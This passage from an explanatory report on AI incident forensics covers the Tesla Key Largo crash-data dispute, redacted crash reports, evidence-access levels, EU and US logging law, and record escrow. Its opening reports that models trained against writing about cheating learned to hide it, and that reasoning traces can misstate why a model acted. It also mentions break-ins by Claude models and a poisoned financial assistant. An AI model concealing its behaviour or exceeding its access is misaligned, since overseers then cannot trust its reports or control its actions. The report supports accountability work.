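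But the reasoning is incomplete evidence about why a model gave an answer. Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced the output. They also cite an experiment in which developers penalized a model for writing about cheating and found that such training can lead models to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. In Anthropic's edited transcripts, Mythos 5 wrote far more often that its target might be real, but went ahead just as often.

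Investigators should therefore check a written explanation against other records, much as the NTSB did with the driver's statement in Katy. If the reasoning cites the line about 5 mg tablets as the cause, for example, they can edit that line and replay the request.

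## Who keeps the records and who may read them

A complete record doesn't help investigators if its holder can't find it or won't release it. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, a Tesla car sent the company detailed data on what its software had detected. The people suing the company did not see that data until late 2024.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

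Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Autopilot computer compiles this data after a crash into a package called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video" that shows what the software was detecting and planning.

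Tesla searched its servers using the identification numbers for the car's Autopilot computer and for the trip. It found a diagnostic log and video from the forward camera but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had already handed over all the log data it had.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and in October their experts recovered the entire snapshot. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) describes how they did it. A hacker who studies Tesla computers as a hobby copied the data directly from the chip, without using Tesla's software. A former Secret Service specialist checked each step and made a copy for each party. The data included Tesla's automatic confirmation that it had received the snapshot, and the company then admitted that it had possessed the data all along.

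Thadani and Siddiqui explain in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how both copies of the crash data were nearly lost. After Tesla confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. An Autopilot manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy on the central database, most likely along with a large batch of other files.

The police had also tried to get the data in June 2019, when an investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician with no forensic training connected them to another car and told the investigator that the file was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could have started a software update that overwrote the snapshot.

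The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and trying to destroy it. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there was not enough evidence of intent. She ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing the data. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in a separate Florida case that October, a state judge found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to produce documents.

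### What the recovered data showed

The augmented video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph a car travels 91 feet per second. If hard braking slows it by 26 feet per second every second, the distance it needs to stop is

91²/(2 × 26) ≈ 160 feet

So if the car had braked hard as soon as it detected the SUV, it might just have stopped in time. A warning at that point would have been too late, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 137 feet before braking. But the plaintiffs said that separate log data, which Tesla had also been late to produce, showed the radar detecting the SUV from over 350 feet away. A driver warned at that distance would have needed about 297 feet to stop. The car gave its last alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when it was about 150 feet away.

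Tesla's lawyer told the jury the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both may be right. The jury blamed McGee for 67% of the harm and Tesla for 33%.

Some of the testimony mattered more to other Tesla owners than the video did. Tesla's representative said that in 2019 the company's automatic emergency braking would not act in a T-junction collision, a limit that applied to every car with the same system. Tesla also argued that McGee had disabled the braking by pressing the accelerator, but that explanation concerns only one driver.

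In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, while the case was pending before a federal appeals court, outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes the attorneys general's arguments.

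The confirmation message stored in the car is worth copying. A hospital could require the dosing company to return a signed receipt for every log entry it accepts, with a hash of the entry. If the company later couldn't find the entry, the receipt would prove that the company had received it. If somebody then recovered a copy, the hash would show whether it was genuine.

### Crash reports with the explanation blacked out

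American carmakers have to report certain crashes to the regulator, NHTSA, if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The public can read these reports, except for the parts a company has marked confidential.

On the night of 6 October 2025, a truck hit a Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. The Tesla's driver died, and the highway patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to one of Tesla's reports by location, month, time and car model. In the report, Tesla listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. Tesla blacked out its description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was approved for that road.

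Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes a similar case in Mesa, Arizona, on 31 October. Another 2020 Model 3 had stopped on a freeway when a pickup truck hit it from behind, and the driver died. Tesla redacted the same three fields.

Tesla's stated reason in both cases was "confidential business information", and Electrek reports that the company makes the same redactions in 99.9% of its crash reports. A detailed description of a crash might help competitors by revealing how the software works, but a version number seems less likely to help them.

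Outside investigators, however, would gain a lot from knowing which software versions the cars were running. The cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there, which Tesla drivers have complained about for years. Or the drivers may have fallen ill, and the system may have stopped the cars or kept them stopped. If both cars had just received the same new version, a software fault would be more likely. Investigators could also use the versions to identify other cars at risk.

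NHTSA receives the full reports and can investigate, but the redactions prevent families, independent engineers and other carmakers from checking its work. Electrek could not establish whether the police in such cases received the raw data or only Tesla's interpretation of it. After a fatal crash in Clute, Texas, police suspected a medical episode, while Tesla's report put the car's speed at 104 mph, which was missing from the public account. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from the same redacted files.

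Regulators can also keep secret what they knew before a crash. In April 2026, the Dutch authority approved a version of Tesla's driver-assistance software and, at Tesla's request, sealed its own safety review. If the software later fails, outsiders won't be able to check whether the review covered that kind of failure.

### How access limits the conclusion

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access to an AI system. Investigators with white-box access have the model's weights, training data and training records. With grey-box access, they have records of the system's use, such as logs, instructions, retrieved documents and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. With black-box access, they have only inputs, outputs and whatever else they can observe from outside. The table applies the three levels to the overdose.

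| Access | Who usually has it | What they could establish | What they would still need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | The developer | How likely "5" was, and whether somebody had altered the weights | The hospital's own documents |
| Grey-box | The hospital | Whether the protocol had lost its decimal point | The model's scores, to tell a shared flaw from a faulty chip |
| Black-box | A regulator or coroner at the start of a case | Whether the service still recommends overdoses | Proof that the service still runs the same model |

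These levels are simplifications, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge, because real investigators often have part of one level and part of another. For example, a developer that rents its servers may have the weights but not the machines' hardware error counts.

Their invented case involves an AI assistant at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces this to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious document in its files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful behaviour on a substitute model, but it has low confidence because it can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its inputs, and the developer has since updated the real model.

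In the earlier overdose calculation, investigators with the server's full records blamed a hardware fault. If they had only been able to send requests to the same version of the model, the replay result would have pointed to a shared flaw, and they would have blamed the wrong cause even with sound reasoning.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the people first affected by a failure often have the least access to the evidence that would best explain it. The developer usually has the most access and can therefore give the most detailed explanation, but it may also be the defendant, with the strongest motive to favour an explanation that clears its product. Even the developer's internal methods, such as tracing a behaviour to training data, give only approximate results that outsiders find hard to reproduce.

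### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on who keeps an AI system's records and who may read them. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which would probably include software that recommends drug doses.

| Article | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | The system must automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that others can trace how it functioned |
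| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The organization using the system must do the same, and must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| 73 | The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died |

Under Article 73, the provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For medical devices, the article covers only violations of fundamental rights, and a death would fall under the separate rules for such devices.

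The Act's rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to those in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. A company could perhaps satisfy it for a dosing assistant by recording times, requests, answers and errors. That log would reveal a misprinted protocol, but it would omit the random seed, the token scores, the hash of the loaded weights and the state of the cache. Without these, investigators could not tell whether the cause was a rare draw, a flipped bit or another patient's cached data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the Act defines no way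 to prove which version of a model was running.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A common format would make logs from different companies easier to compare, but companies don't have to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it.

American states have concentrated on much larger disasters. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a death caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. One overdose caused by an ordinary mistake would probably not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes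 effect in January 2027, requires similar reports within 72 hours. Neither law specifies the technical log needed to explain an incident.

Six months is also short compared with the time it can take to sue and request data. If Tesla had deleted the Key Largo snapshot after six months, it would have been gone in October 2019, but the family sued in April 2021 and first asked for the data in May 2023. A better rule would suspend deletion of the log, the old weights and the software as soon as anyone reports a death that might involve the system.

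### Cost and privacy

Storage costs are a weak reason to delete the basic record. At 2 million recommendations a week and 0.4 MB for each context, six months of records take up about 21 TB. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping six months of records for the whole fleet would cost about $420 a month, and keeping ten years would cost about $8,300 a month. Storing cached computation would cost far more, but an operator would save it only after a trigger.

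Privacy is a stronger reason to restrict access. The contexts contain medical records, and finding out how often a trigger occurs requires searching millions of other people's records as well as the dead patient's. The companies that hold the records could run the search themselves and release only the totals, but investigators couldn't check the search. Tesla, for example, searched its own servers and wrongly reported that the snapshot had never arrived.

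Sealed storage is one compromise. The operator encrypts each record when it creates it, and splits the key so that nobody can open the record alone. Suppose the key is the number 7. The operator picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the line

y = 7 + 3x

to calculate one share for each party. The hospital gets the value at x = 1, which is 10, the developer gets 13 (x = 2), and the regulator gets 16 (x = 3). Any two of them can reconstruct the line. From 10 and 16, the hospital and the regulator work out a slope of (16 − 10)/(3 − 1) = 3, and so a key of 10 − 3 = 7. One share alone would fit any key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic based on remainders.

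With this arrangement, the developer can't block an investigation by refusing to cooperate, and none of the three can browse patients' records alone. When the retention period ends, they delete their shares, which makes the records unreadable. The operator could still seal a false record, though, as with a hash-chained log.

### Trade secrets and independent investigators

The weights may be the developer's most valuable property, so the developer can't be expected to hand them to every plaintiff. It could instead place them in escrow, where a third party stores them and releases them only under agreed conditions. Storing a new 140 GB version every week for two years would take about 15 TB. The third party would also need the software that runs the model. For five years the Florida police held a computer containing the evidence they wanted, but according to Kushner, only Tesla could decode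 the format.

Escrow gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. A developer worried about this could keep the weights in its own building and give the third party only their hashes, along with a binding promise not to delete the weights. This protects better against theft but makes it easier for the developer to lose or destroy the weights, although the hashes would prevent it from substituting another version undetected.

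Investigators could sometimes run replays on the developer's machines and leave with only the results, without taking the weights. The developer could check their report for trade secrets but should have no say over its conclusions. Anthropic chose to give the evaluator METR access to investigate the break-ins by its Claude models, but after a death, investigators should have access whether or not the developer agrees.

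Being present is also not enough to secure the records. The police investigator in Florida watched the Tesla technician closely and still left without the snapshot. The inspection in October 2024 succeeded because the experts first made exact copies and gave one to each party, so a mistake in the later analysis could not destroy the evidence.

Insurers could require some of this before legislators do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers make a structured forensic report a condition of settling major claims, and approve panels of technical specialists in advance. An insurer has its own reason to want the true cause, because it may cover hundreds of hospitals that use the same model. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one shared flaw could bring claims from many customers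 at once.

An insurer might still keep a useful finding to itself. Trout and colleagues therefore also recommend a shared database of incidents, mandatory disclosure of severe ones, and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymous reports would rarely identify the copy involved, so they couldn't replace its log. But a nurse who caught a tenfold overdose could report it without fear of blame, and investigators would learn of near misses the hospital never recorded.
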